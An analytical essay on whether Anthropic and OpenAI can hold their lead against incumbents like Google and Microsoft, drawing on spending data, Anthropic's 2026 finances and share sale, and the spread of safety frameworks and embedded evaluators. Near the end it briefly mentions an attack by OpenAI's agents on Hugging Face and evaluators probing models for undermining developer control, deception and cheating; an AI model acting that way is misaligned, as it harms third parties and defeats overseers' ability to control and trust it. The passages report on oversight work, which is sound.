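*Greening Goliaths versus Emerging Davids* (Hockerts and Wüstenhagen, 2010) offers a theory of such cases for companies that try to make an industry greener or fairer. New companies, the Davids, tend to act first because they have strong ideals and no existing business to protect. Established companies, the Goliaths, respond once the newcomers have shown that customers are interested. The Goliaths usually adopt a weaker version of the standard the Davids set, but they bring it to far more people. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen argue that an industry changes through the combined efforts of both groups.

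Suppose a small company with 2 percent of the market removes all the pollution from its products. An incumbent with 50 percent then copies the cheapest measures and removes 30 percent of the pollution from its own. If all the products started out equally dirty, the small company has cut the industry's pollution by 2 percent and the incumbent has cut it by 15 percent, more than seven times as much. On this theory, a pioneer can have been worth founding even if it loses nearly all of its customers.

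The arithmetic works because pollution adds up, so every tonne removed helps. Some of the harm from AI adds up in the same way. If the big companies copied half of Anthropic's methods for making chatbots honest, many people would get more honest answers. But a catastrophe may depend on the least careful company, because a terrorist will use whichever model has the weakest filter. A weakened precaution can then do much less good than one would expect from the number of people it covers.

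Hockerts and Wüstenhagen also based the theory on examples, and they didn't measure how often incumbents respond or how much they leave out. The theory explains Signal and WhatsApp rather well in hindsight, but it would have been less useful in 2013 for predicting that WhatsApp would adopt the encryption and leave out much of the rest.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic are pioneers

Applying this history to AI requires deciding what kind of company OpenAI and Anthropic are. Chan and colleagues call OpenAI and Netscape first movers, although people had browsed the web with Mosaic before Navigator and had talked to chatbots for years before ChatGPT. Slack wasn't first either, since businesses could buy a chat service called Campfire in 2006. In Golder and Tellis's terms, Netscape and Slack were early leaders, the kind of company that usually does well. These two companies, the favourite warnings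 for AI pioneers, are therefore exceptions to the best statistics on the subject, unless software has made it harder for early leaders to succeed than it was in the age of sewing machines.

The label also changes with the market.

| Market | Who came first | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access to large language models | OpenAI, in 2020 | Pioneer | Follower |
| Chatbots for the general public | Smaller companies, before ChatGPT | Early leader | Follower |
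| AI tools for programmers | Start-ups such as Kite and Tabnine | Follower | Follower, possibly the early leader |

In Golder and Tellis's post-war categories, 44 percent of pioneers failed and 6 percent still led, while 6 percent of early leaders failed and 44 percent still led. Calling OpenAI an early leader instead of a pioneer therefore cuts its expected chance of failure from 44 percent to 6 percent. A difference that large is reason to be cautious about using either number, especially since there were only 16 post-war categories, so 6 percent is a single firm.

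It is also too soon to know who the early leader is. That depends on when the market's early growth ends, and people may use AI quite differently in 2030. If the product that most of them eventually want comes from Google in 2028, historians could reasonably decide that Google was the early leader and ChatGPT a forerunner. They would then see ChatGPT as similar to the Altair, the computer that MITS sold in 1975, six years before IBM entered the personal computer market.

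Golder and Tellis mostly measured what had happened decades after a product appeared, while Anthropic's founders think the most important decisions about AI will come much sooner. In the post-war categories, the typical pioneer led its market for five years. That would be disappointing for a maker of video recorders, but it might be long enough for a company that mainly wants to influence how the world handles the arrival of very powerful AI, if the important decisions are made during those years.

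Over a period that short, tracking which product new users choose, as Microsoft did in 1997, is more useful than settling on a label. Navigator still had most of the users then, but Internet Explorer was getting most of the new ones. An AI pioneer whose total sales are rising could be in the same position if most of the people and businesses now starting to use AI are choosing a model that came bundled with another product.

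## Who is winning AI customers, and who supplies the computing power

So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have sold a great deal of AI to businesses despite lacking the incumbents' distribution. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) tracks which companies American businesses pay for AI, using records from Ramp, a company-card and bill-payment service. In October, 44.8 percent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI.

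However, payment data are a poor measure of bundled AI. In January 2025 Google stopped charging businesses about $20 a month extra for Gemini in its Workspace office software. Instead, it included Gemini in ordinary subscriptions and raised the price of a typical plan by about $2. A firm whose staff now use Gemini all day may not be counted as paying for AI at all. The figures that make the pioneers look strongest are therefore also the most likely to miss use of the incumbents' AI.

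### Why the business figures disagree

The investment firm Menlo Ventures measures spending instead of counting customers. Its annual report on business AI, *2026* (2026), includes spending on APIs, which companies use to send work from their own software to a model, paying for each use.

| Share of business API spending | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
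| Google | 21% | 9% |

Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so its numbers are worth checking against another source. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, with more than half of it from businesses. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion. According to Kahn, about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use. If that proportion held, Anthropic took in about $13.6 billion from such customers in the third quarter, while OpenAI took in more than $5 billion from businesses of all kinds. This comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic's revenue includes the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude. Still, Menlo's ratio of a bit less than two to one looks believable.

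Google's API sales may have more than doubled in a year even as its share dropped from 21 to 9 percent. This estimate assumes that API spending grew at the same rate as business spending on AI as a whole, which Menlo found grew 5.4 times, to $177 billion.

Ramp shows a much closer race than Menlo because it gives every firm the same weight. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that Ramp counts a business as an AI customer if it pays any amount for an AI product during the month. If one software company spends $1 million on Claude and nine small firms spend $10,000 each on ChatGPT, Anthropic has 92 percent of the spending but 10 percent of the customers. Kharazian estimates that in the actual market, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers, and that most of that 1 percent are venture-backed firms in technology, finance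 and technical services.

A small survey by the technology site VentureBeat in August produced a third ranking, with OpenAI and Google both ahead of Anthropic as companies' main platform for AI agents. This could be consistent with Menlo's findings, because a company may build its agents on Google's platform, where its data is already stored, but run Claude there because it prefers the model. The survey would count this company under Google, even though much of the money would go to Anthropic. Distribution probably affects platform choice more than it affects the other measures, so Google's better showing there is at least weak evidence for the distribution argument.

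At least half of the Ramp businesses that paid for AI in October paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Of all Ramp's businesses, 56.8 percent paid for AI, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6 percent must have paid both. Many of these firms probably do most of their work with one of the two, as the earlier evidence from Microsoft's cloud suggests, but they already have an account with the other.

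The order can change quickly. According to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026), Anthropic took the lead on Ramp's measure in May with 41 percent to OpenAI's 39, and OpenAI was catching up by August. During Anthropic's weak third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, customers disliked several versions of its Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, while Anthropic's Fable had data-retention problems. He expected Anthropic's growth to recover in the last quarter. October showed little sign of a recovery. Ramp's business customers spent 0.5 percent more on Anthropic's models than in September and 2.1 percent more on OpenAI's, though one month of data from one payment company isn't conclusive.

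Netscape's history is a reason to look at new customers separately from existing ones. Anthropic gained 1.1 percentage points among Ramp's businesses in October, and OpenAI gained nothing. SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes the Grok models, gained 2.2 points and reached 6.3 percent. Kharazian expects a three-way race that pushes prices down, because SpaceXAI has a popular coding product and enormous computing power. On this evidence, the pioneers' fastest-growing competitor is winning paying businesses with a coding tool, much as Anthropic did. It has no office suite in which to include that tool.

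### Coding and everything else

The pioneers' advantage is clearest in coding. Menlo puts the market for AI coding tools at $34 billion and finds that AI-native companies, which were built around AI from the start, have 96 percent of it. The AI laboratories' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. Other companies' coding tools nearly tripled to $10 billion, so the laboratories didn't simply take customers from start-ups such as Cursor.

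Microsoft lost its early lead here despite owning GitHub, partly because programmers can judge quality for themselves. They can find out in minutes whether a coding agent has fixed a bug by running the program. Menlo similarly argues that agents do best where they can act, learn a routine and check the results.

Incumbents are gaining in several other kinds of business software. Menlo puts their share at 91 percent in IT, 88 percent in data science and 68 percent in human resources. In these areas, an agent needs access to records that an existing supplier already holds. For example, an assistant that answers questions about holiday allowance has to read the company's personnel system. The firm that made that system can add an assistant without asking the customer to move data or approve a new supplier, so a competitor gains less from having a better model.

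Most of these incumbents aren't Google or Microsoft, and many don't train frontier models. A human-resources software company can buy access to Claude or GPT through an API and sell it under its own name. Anthropic may earn about the same amount whether that company or a start-up wins the customer.

These categories are also small next to coding, which accounts for 44 percent of the $77.3 billion that businesses spend on AI applications. The pioneers' position depends heavily on coding. Among Ramp's customers, engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Kharazian can assign to a department, and their spending has fallen from its summer high. Most of the recent growth came from customer service, whose share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

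That growth is worth less to Anthropic than it sounds. A chatbot that tracks parcels doesn't need the best model, and Kharazian expects customer-service departments to choose cheap, fast ones. Prices are also falling. The average price of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) fell 21 percent in October while spending barely rose, which implies that Ramp's businesses used over a quarter more tokens.

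However, the share of spending that went to the most expensive models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra, rose from 67.7 to 69.5 percent in the same month. Businesses were still paying for quality in October, but it is unclear whether they will continue to as AI moves into more ordinary work.

### Consumers and the products they already had

Distribution should matter most for consumer products, since most consumers don't test models or read rankings. Three products each have around a billion users by their companies' own counts, though these counts date from different months and measure different things.

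| Product | Users, by the company's count | When |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 900 million a week | February 2026 |
| Gemini app | Over 750 million a month | End of 2025 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | May 2025 |
| Microsoft's Copilot assistants | 150 million a month | October 2025 |

Claude had far fewer consumer users than ChatGPT or Gemini at the time, and Anthropic published no regular count to compare with these figures. The figures are too old to rank the products in December 2026, but are more useful for showing how much each company benefits from its existing distribution channels.

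ChatGPT's number is the most impressive because it counts weekly users, and those people had to seek the product out. Someone who asks one question in a month counts as a monthly user but appears in only one of that month's weekly totals. Meta AI's number is the least informative because Meta put the assistant into its apps' search boxes, where people can use it without deliberately choosing an AI product. Reaching a billion users this way confirms that Meta has very good distribution, but it doesn't show that anyone would miss the assistant if Meta removed it.

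### Copilot and Gemini as tests

Sales of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and Outlook, look very disappointing for anyone who expects distribution to win AI customers. In January 2026, more than two years after Copilot went on sale, Microsoft said it had sold 15 million paid subscriptions to it. Businesses were paying for more than 450 million Office subscriptions at the time, so only about one in thirty of those came with the assistant.

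But the full Copilot cost $30 a month on top of Office, so its sales show only that familiarity and convenience aren't enough to sell an expensive assistant, not what happens when one comes at no extra charge. Microsoft also included a more limited Copilot chat at no extra charge, and the number of paid subscriptions doesn't show how many employees found that good enough and never asked their employer for ChatGPT.

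Microsoft's Copilot competes with the pioneers but also uses their models. It began with OpenAI's, and Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude in September 2025. So some of the money Microsoft earns by bundling Copilot goes to the companies that bundling is supposed to drive out of the market.

Gemini is a better test, because Google does give it away. Google puts AI-written summaries at the top of many search results, and by July 2025 these had 2 billion monthly users. In January 2026, Apple agreed to base the next version of Siri on Gemini models, which gave Google a way into the one large phone operating system it doesn't own.

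Google had nearly all these channels in 2023, including the phones and the browser, but Bard did poorly. The Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million that October, after Google released a popular image editor. By then, Google also had a product people wanted to use. This is roughly what the distribution argument predicts, and it means a pioneer can't assume that an incumbent will keep failing because it failed before.

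A US court has put some limits on how Google can use those channels. In September 2025 Amit Mehta, the judge in the US government's search case, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or the Gemini app. Google may still pay a phone maker to install Gemini or make it the default, as long as the phone maker remains free to offer rivals. In December Mehta limited default agreements to one year, so OpenAI or Anthropic can bid again each year. They would be bidding against a company with far larger profits from other products. Google appealed against the judgment in January 2026.

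The limits also don't cover Google's own products, and Google doesn't need a phone maker's agreement to put Gemini into Chrome or Workspace. Meta took a harsher approach in October 2025, when it announced that it would shut general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT out of the WhatsApp service that businesses use to reach customers. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December. Excluding competitors did much of the damage to Netscape, so this kind of conduct is more worrying for the pioneers than a free assistant in a search box.

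### How far Google has caught up

Google has caught up in capability, or very nearly. Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its overall index at the end of October 2026, when only selected users could try it. In November it ranked a later model, Gemini 4 Neon, third behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon scored about the same as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

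Price is the more serious threat. A customer who can get the same coding work for half the price needs a good reason to keep paying for Claude. Menlo's figures don't rule out customers switching for this reason, because they stop in September, before Google released any of these models. Google's 9 percent share of API spending therefore reflects how businesses judged an older and weaker Gemini. If the share is still around 9 percent in a year, even with Google's models this close to the best, that will be evidence against the distribution argument among programmers.

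Meta's apps reach billions of people, but that distribution hasn't been enough for it to match Anthropic on capability. Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder a score of 44 in November, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

### What Anthropic earns and what it owes

Anthropic's revenue has grown too fast for most comparisons to be useful. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the earlier figures from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its first public sale of shares. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) adds the third quarter from an amended version.

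| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion |

Anthropic took in slightly more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025. A lot of this came from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Growth then slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters, roughly a tenth of the approximately $6 billion increase it would otherwise have had.

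Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss on a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity and on $5 billion of computing power rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term ones. Without the charge for donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

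Those short-term contracts indicate that Anthropic was short of computing capacity, since a company with capacity to spare doesn't pay extra to rent more at short notice. In the same situation, Google could decide how to divide its own capacity between Gemini and rental customers, while Anthropic had to pay whatever others were asking.

Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on developing new models rather than serving customers. Kahn reports that running its models for customers cost the company $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter alone. The difference goes largely to research and training new models. Selling access to today's Claude is very profitable, but Anthropic has to keep spending on development to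 have a competitive Claude next year. A pioneer that stopped this spending could be very profitable for a few months, until its models fell behind.

By early November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and data centres. News reports from the week before gave totals between $542 billion and $800 billion, depending on whether they included leases and optional capacity. Some of the contracts run for twenty years. Over that time, the total averages about $45 billion a year, which is less than the $68 billion annual rate that Anthropic's revenue had already reached in the third quarter. But the payments will be uneven, because contracts with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion end in 2029 and one set of data-centre leases costs $125.2 billion over five years.

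At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases from Anthropic. Anthropic was soon committed to paying others about $83 for every dollar of those contracts. It has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign for several years with a minimum spend. Such contracts would narrow the gap and make it harder for Google to win those customers over.

Anthropic does not appear close to failing. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and by Rijo's figures its computing costs fell from 251 percent of revenue in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The commitments are a bet that demand will keep growing. If it does, signing early will look like a good decision, because rivals will have to rent computing power at short notice. If growth stops, Anthropic will still owe most of the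 money and will find it much harder to afford holding back a profitable model for safety reasons.

### Suppliers that also compete

Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, resell its models, own shares in it, use Claude themselves and sell their own AI. Anthropic calls these relationships "multifaceted and complex" in the prospectus. Forlini reports that Anthropic worries the cloud firms could put their own computing needs first when capacity is short, and that supplying Anthropic could teach them enough about its business to plan against it.

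Anthropic owes these three companies at least $269 billion in total. Its commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the prospectus and its first amendment. The cloud companies also bring in many of Anthropic's customers. McEachran reports that 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through Amazon and Google, and that sales through cloud partners were 48 percent of the total between January and September 2026. Anthropic's revenue multiplied over that period, but the company didn't become any less reliant on other companies' channels.

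It became less reliant on a few big buyers. Two customers each provided 12 percent of revenue in 2025. By September 2026 none provided more than 10 percent, and the top five together provided about a quarter.

SpaceX is a newer and more awkward supplier, because SpaceXAI is the rival now growing fastest among Ramp's businesses. Under the first deal, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that an emergency move off SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Anthropic could easily afford that, but it would struggle to find the same amount of computing power elsewhere within 90 days, particularly since it has signed further deals with SpaceX since then.

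Anthropic spent years building software that moves jobs between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, so it can shift at least some work if one supplier raises prices. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory would have, but distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has electricity and permits. Being able to use four kinds of chip doesn't help much when every data centre is full.

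Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment from them. Over time this should replace the expensive short-term rentals. It will do less to free the company from its competitors, because Google ($20 billion) and Amazon ($15 billion) are among the largest sources of potential finance for its infrastructure, behind the chip company Broadcom ($42 billion).

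These arrangements also give Anthropic leverage, because its suppliers have good reasons to keep it in business. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips to lease them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of it. If Anthropic couldn't pay its rent, Broadcom might have to cover it. Google would lose one of its largest cloud customers, and Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic would collapse in value. In one quarter of early 2026, Amazon recorded more income from the rising value of its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising.

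Google benefits if Anthropic survives, but it can still gain by taking Anthropic's customers. Google owned 13.7 percent of Anthropic after the November share sale. If it persuaded some customers to switch from Claude to Gemini, and this moved $1 billion of profit from Anthropic to Google, Google would bear about $137 million of the loss as a shareholder and still be about $863 million ahead. It might also lose some cloud business, but Anthropic has to pay for much of its contracted capacity even if it doesn't use it. Google may therefore do best if Anthropic can pay its bills but Claude is a little worse than Gemini.

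Claude's popularity is Anthropic's best protection against cloud companies dropping the model or giving it poor service. Businesses want to use Claude through the cloud they already have, so a cloud company that treated it badly would risk losing those businesses to a competitor. That protection lasts only while customers care which model they get. If Gemini became an acceptable substitute, Google would risk losing far fewer customers by treating Claude badly, and Anthropic could lose whatever part of its 48 percent share depends on the cloud companies.

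### What the share sale changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic sold the shares for $83 and raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, although American share indexes were at their lowest in seven months.

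The sale made it much less likely that Anthropic will run out of money soon. Existing shareholders were selling only about 3 percent of the shares in the planned offering, so nearly all the proceeds went to the company. The proceeds and the money it had in September give it almost $228 billion in available funds. That would cover about a quarter of its spending commitments, and Anthropic needs revenue from customers to pay for the rest.

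Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that a group including Anthropic's suppliers Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD agreed to buy $26 billion of its stock, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Some of that money will presumably return to the suppliers as payment for chips and cloud services, so their purchases may not reflect independent confidence in Anthropic.

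*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the two companies' combined paper profit on their Anthropic stakes at about $260 billion. Amazon lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for notes convertible into shares at $2.09 or $5.05 each. It has converted only some of them and now owns 14.7 percent of the company. Converting the rest would raise its stake to 23.8 percent.

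The suppliers' shares carry no votes in ordinary company decisions, and they become voting shares only when someone unconnected to the supplier buys them. So Amazon could own almost a quarter of Anthropic and still have no vote on whether Anthropic releases a model. It could still influence Anthropic in other ways, because Anthropic will eventually need to renew its cloud contracts, and Amazon will be one of the few companies with enough computing power to offer.

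## Whether rivals have copied safety practices

Anthropic has enough money and customers to stay near the frontier for now, but this helps with safety mainly if it leads other developers to act differently. Several have published policies that resemble Anthropic's, and one made a promise in almost the same words. Such policies have clearly spread, but it is harder to tell who caused this and whether the policies restrain the developers that adopted them.

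### Telling influence from coincidence

If a rival copied a safety practice from Anthropic, Anthropic should have adopted it first. An admission from the rival, or the same distinctive wording in both companies' promises, would be much better evidence of copying than the order of adoption.

A rival can adopt a safety practice after Anthropic does without having copied it, even when no shared accident or approaching law prompted them both. Researchers take their ideas with them when they change employers, and people worried about the same danger may well think of the same precaution.

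Even when rivals adopt a safety practice because a law requires it, Anthropic may have influenced them indirectly, if legislators took the rule from its policy. Influence through law should last longer than imitation. But Anthropic had little influence if legislators would have written much the same rule anyway.

### From one company's policy to California law

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put Anthropic's own models at level 2. A model that made it substantially easier to cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, would reach level 3 and need much stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to test for such abilities as it scaled up, and to pause if its safeguards were too weak for its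 models. It hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that competition would then push them all to solve safety problems, because they would have to do so before building bigger models.

OpenAI announced five weeks later that it was writing its own policy, and published a trial version in December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Four days after that, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. The European Union published a code of practice in July 2025, describing one accepted way to meet its AI Act's requirements for the most powerful general-purpose models. California's governor signed SB 53 that September.

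| Step | What it kept | What it left looser | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Tests for dangerous abilities, with limits on releasing or further developing risky models | OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisers | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | Capability thresholds and regular tests | A range of possible safeguards, with no firm rule about stopping | Google |
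| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Published thresholds and a promise not to build or release a model that couldn't be kept below them | Each company chose its own thresholds | Nobody |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A written framework and risk assessment before release, plus incident reports and, in most cases, outside evaluation | Companies still proposed their own limits on risk | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
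| California's SB 53, 2025 | A published framework that the developer must follow, plus incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | No duty to promise a pause | California's attorney general |

Far more companies committed to the practice at Seoul, including some not known for a focus on safety. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks by the deadline, and xAI published a draft. But companies faced no penalty for breaking the promise. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also signed, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that it still had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline.

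Meta refused to sign the voluntary European code and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, but both must still meet the AI Act requirements that the code covers. The Commission's power to fine developers was due to start in August 2026.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can choose its own thresholds and rewrite them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit over a broken promise than about the fine.

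### The promise to stop

The promise to pause was the most demanding part of the 2023 policy, and it has held up worst. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

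Exceptions to safety commitments seem to have spread along with the commitments. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them. In April, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had put a similar exception in a footnote to its policy in October 2024, and it weakened its pause commitment further in 2026. Each company had an obvious reason to want such a clause, so the other two may not have copied Anthropic. But if Anthropic gets credit when rivals adopt precautions after it does, it must also get blame for these exceptions.

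Writing, publishing and following a safety framework became legal duties while the contents of the frameworks became less demanding. The Future of Life Institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that some still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's review panel, said in comments the institute published that companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was "demonstrably unsafe".

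The companies have not entirely given up on pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown within days of each other in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one too. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers all require several companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on verifiable terms. None of the three offered to go first, so each could easily match the others' promises without having to do anything yet.

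The most forceful restraint on a released frontier model that year came from the government. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Neither restriction had an obvious connection to Anthropic's example of writing a framework.

### How much credit Anthropic deserves

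Anthropic published its safety policy about three months before OpenAI and eight months before DeepMind, which supports the claim that they copied it, but the other evidence for copying is weaker.

The idea came largely from outside Anthropic. The company credited ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, with originating the approach that inspired its policy. ARC Evals published a general account of responsible scaling a week after Anthropic released that policy. In May 2023 a group that included researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already argued that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide about training and release. By autumn the basic idea belonged less to any one company than to a small research community, in which many people knew one another and some had worked together.

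Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government also invited the leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI's October announcement came a day before the government published the companies' responses, so the summit explains its timing at least as well as Anthropic's influence does. When DeepMind published its framework, it cited the wider discussion of "responsible capability scaling", a phrase the British government had used as a heading in its guidance.

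Still, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit itself to a complete policy, and it did so while selling a competing product. Government officials who asked OpenAI or Google for a framework could then point to a working example, which made it hard for either company to call the idea impractical. Without Anthropic, frameworks would probably still have appeared, but later and perhaps with vaguer promises to stop.

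The same goes for SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and then asked a group of academics for advice. Their emphasis on transparency shaped the law he signed a year later. He and the bill's author had their own reasons to regulate AI, but requiring a safety framework is easier when the biggest companies already publish one, and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. The law is better evidence of influence than OpenAI's framework because it also binds developers that would never have followed Anthropic's example.

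Amodei's claim that recruits make rivals more interested in Anthropic's practices is much harder to test, because he gives no example with dates to check. Safety frameworks could be one of the practices he means, but the summit deadlines would be enough to explain why rivals adopted those.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators give Anthropic a better claim to have changed a competitor's behaviour. In September 2026, Amodei committed to admitting them to Anthropic. Their job includes testing finished models, examining how the company trains them, checking whether it follows its own safety practices, and reporting incidents. He thought such evaluators were the main way to verify any later agreement to slow down.

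On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls this a response to Anthropic's pledge. The wording supports him, since both men promised "employee-like access", an unusual phrase for two competitors to choose independently in the same month.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July could also explain the timing of Altman's promise. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) places the promise after both the details of that attack and Anthropic's announcement. The attack left OpenAI badly needing to reassure people, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI made this particular promise, in these words, at most eleven days after Anthropic did. Eleven days is also too soon for many candidates to have turned OpenAI down over the issue, so if concern about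 staff influenced the promise, OpenAI was probably worried about losing them in future.

Anthropic's public promise to make access continuous built on an earlier pilot. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's account of the pilot, describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models months earlier, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot therefore showed that four competitors would give the same outsider access.

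### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord covers more than hypothetical future systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it deals with internal controls, outside scrutiny and board oversight. All of it is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

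According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could seemingly satisfy the Accord by hiring an auditor to visit once a year and check that its procedures exist, without giving anybody the access that Amodei had promised. Basu summarised the terms as instructions for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

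So the Accord spread a weaker version to more companies, much as the Seoul commitments had. It also gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it said it was fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge from 12 September.

### Who has let evaluators in

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

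Three weeks later the team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and how much its findings depended on the redacted material.

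Anthropic's reason is fair, since publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race more dangerous. But withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which reason was behind a particular redaction. Even with the redactions, the report made people worry about how close the leading companies were to AI that can improve itself, and MPR News reports that some in the field called for new regulation.

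OpenAI's version began on 16 November with four organisations, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains. They have different jobs:

- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.
- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
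- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
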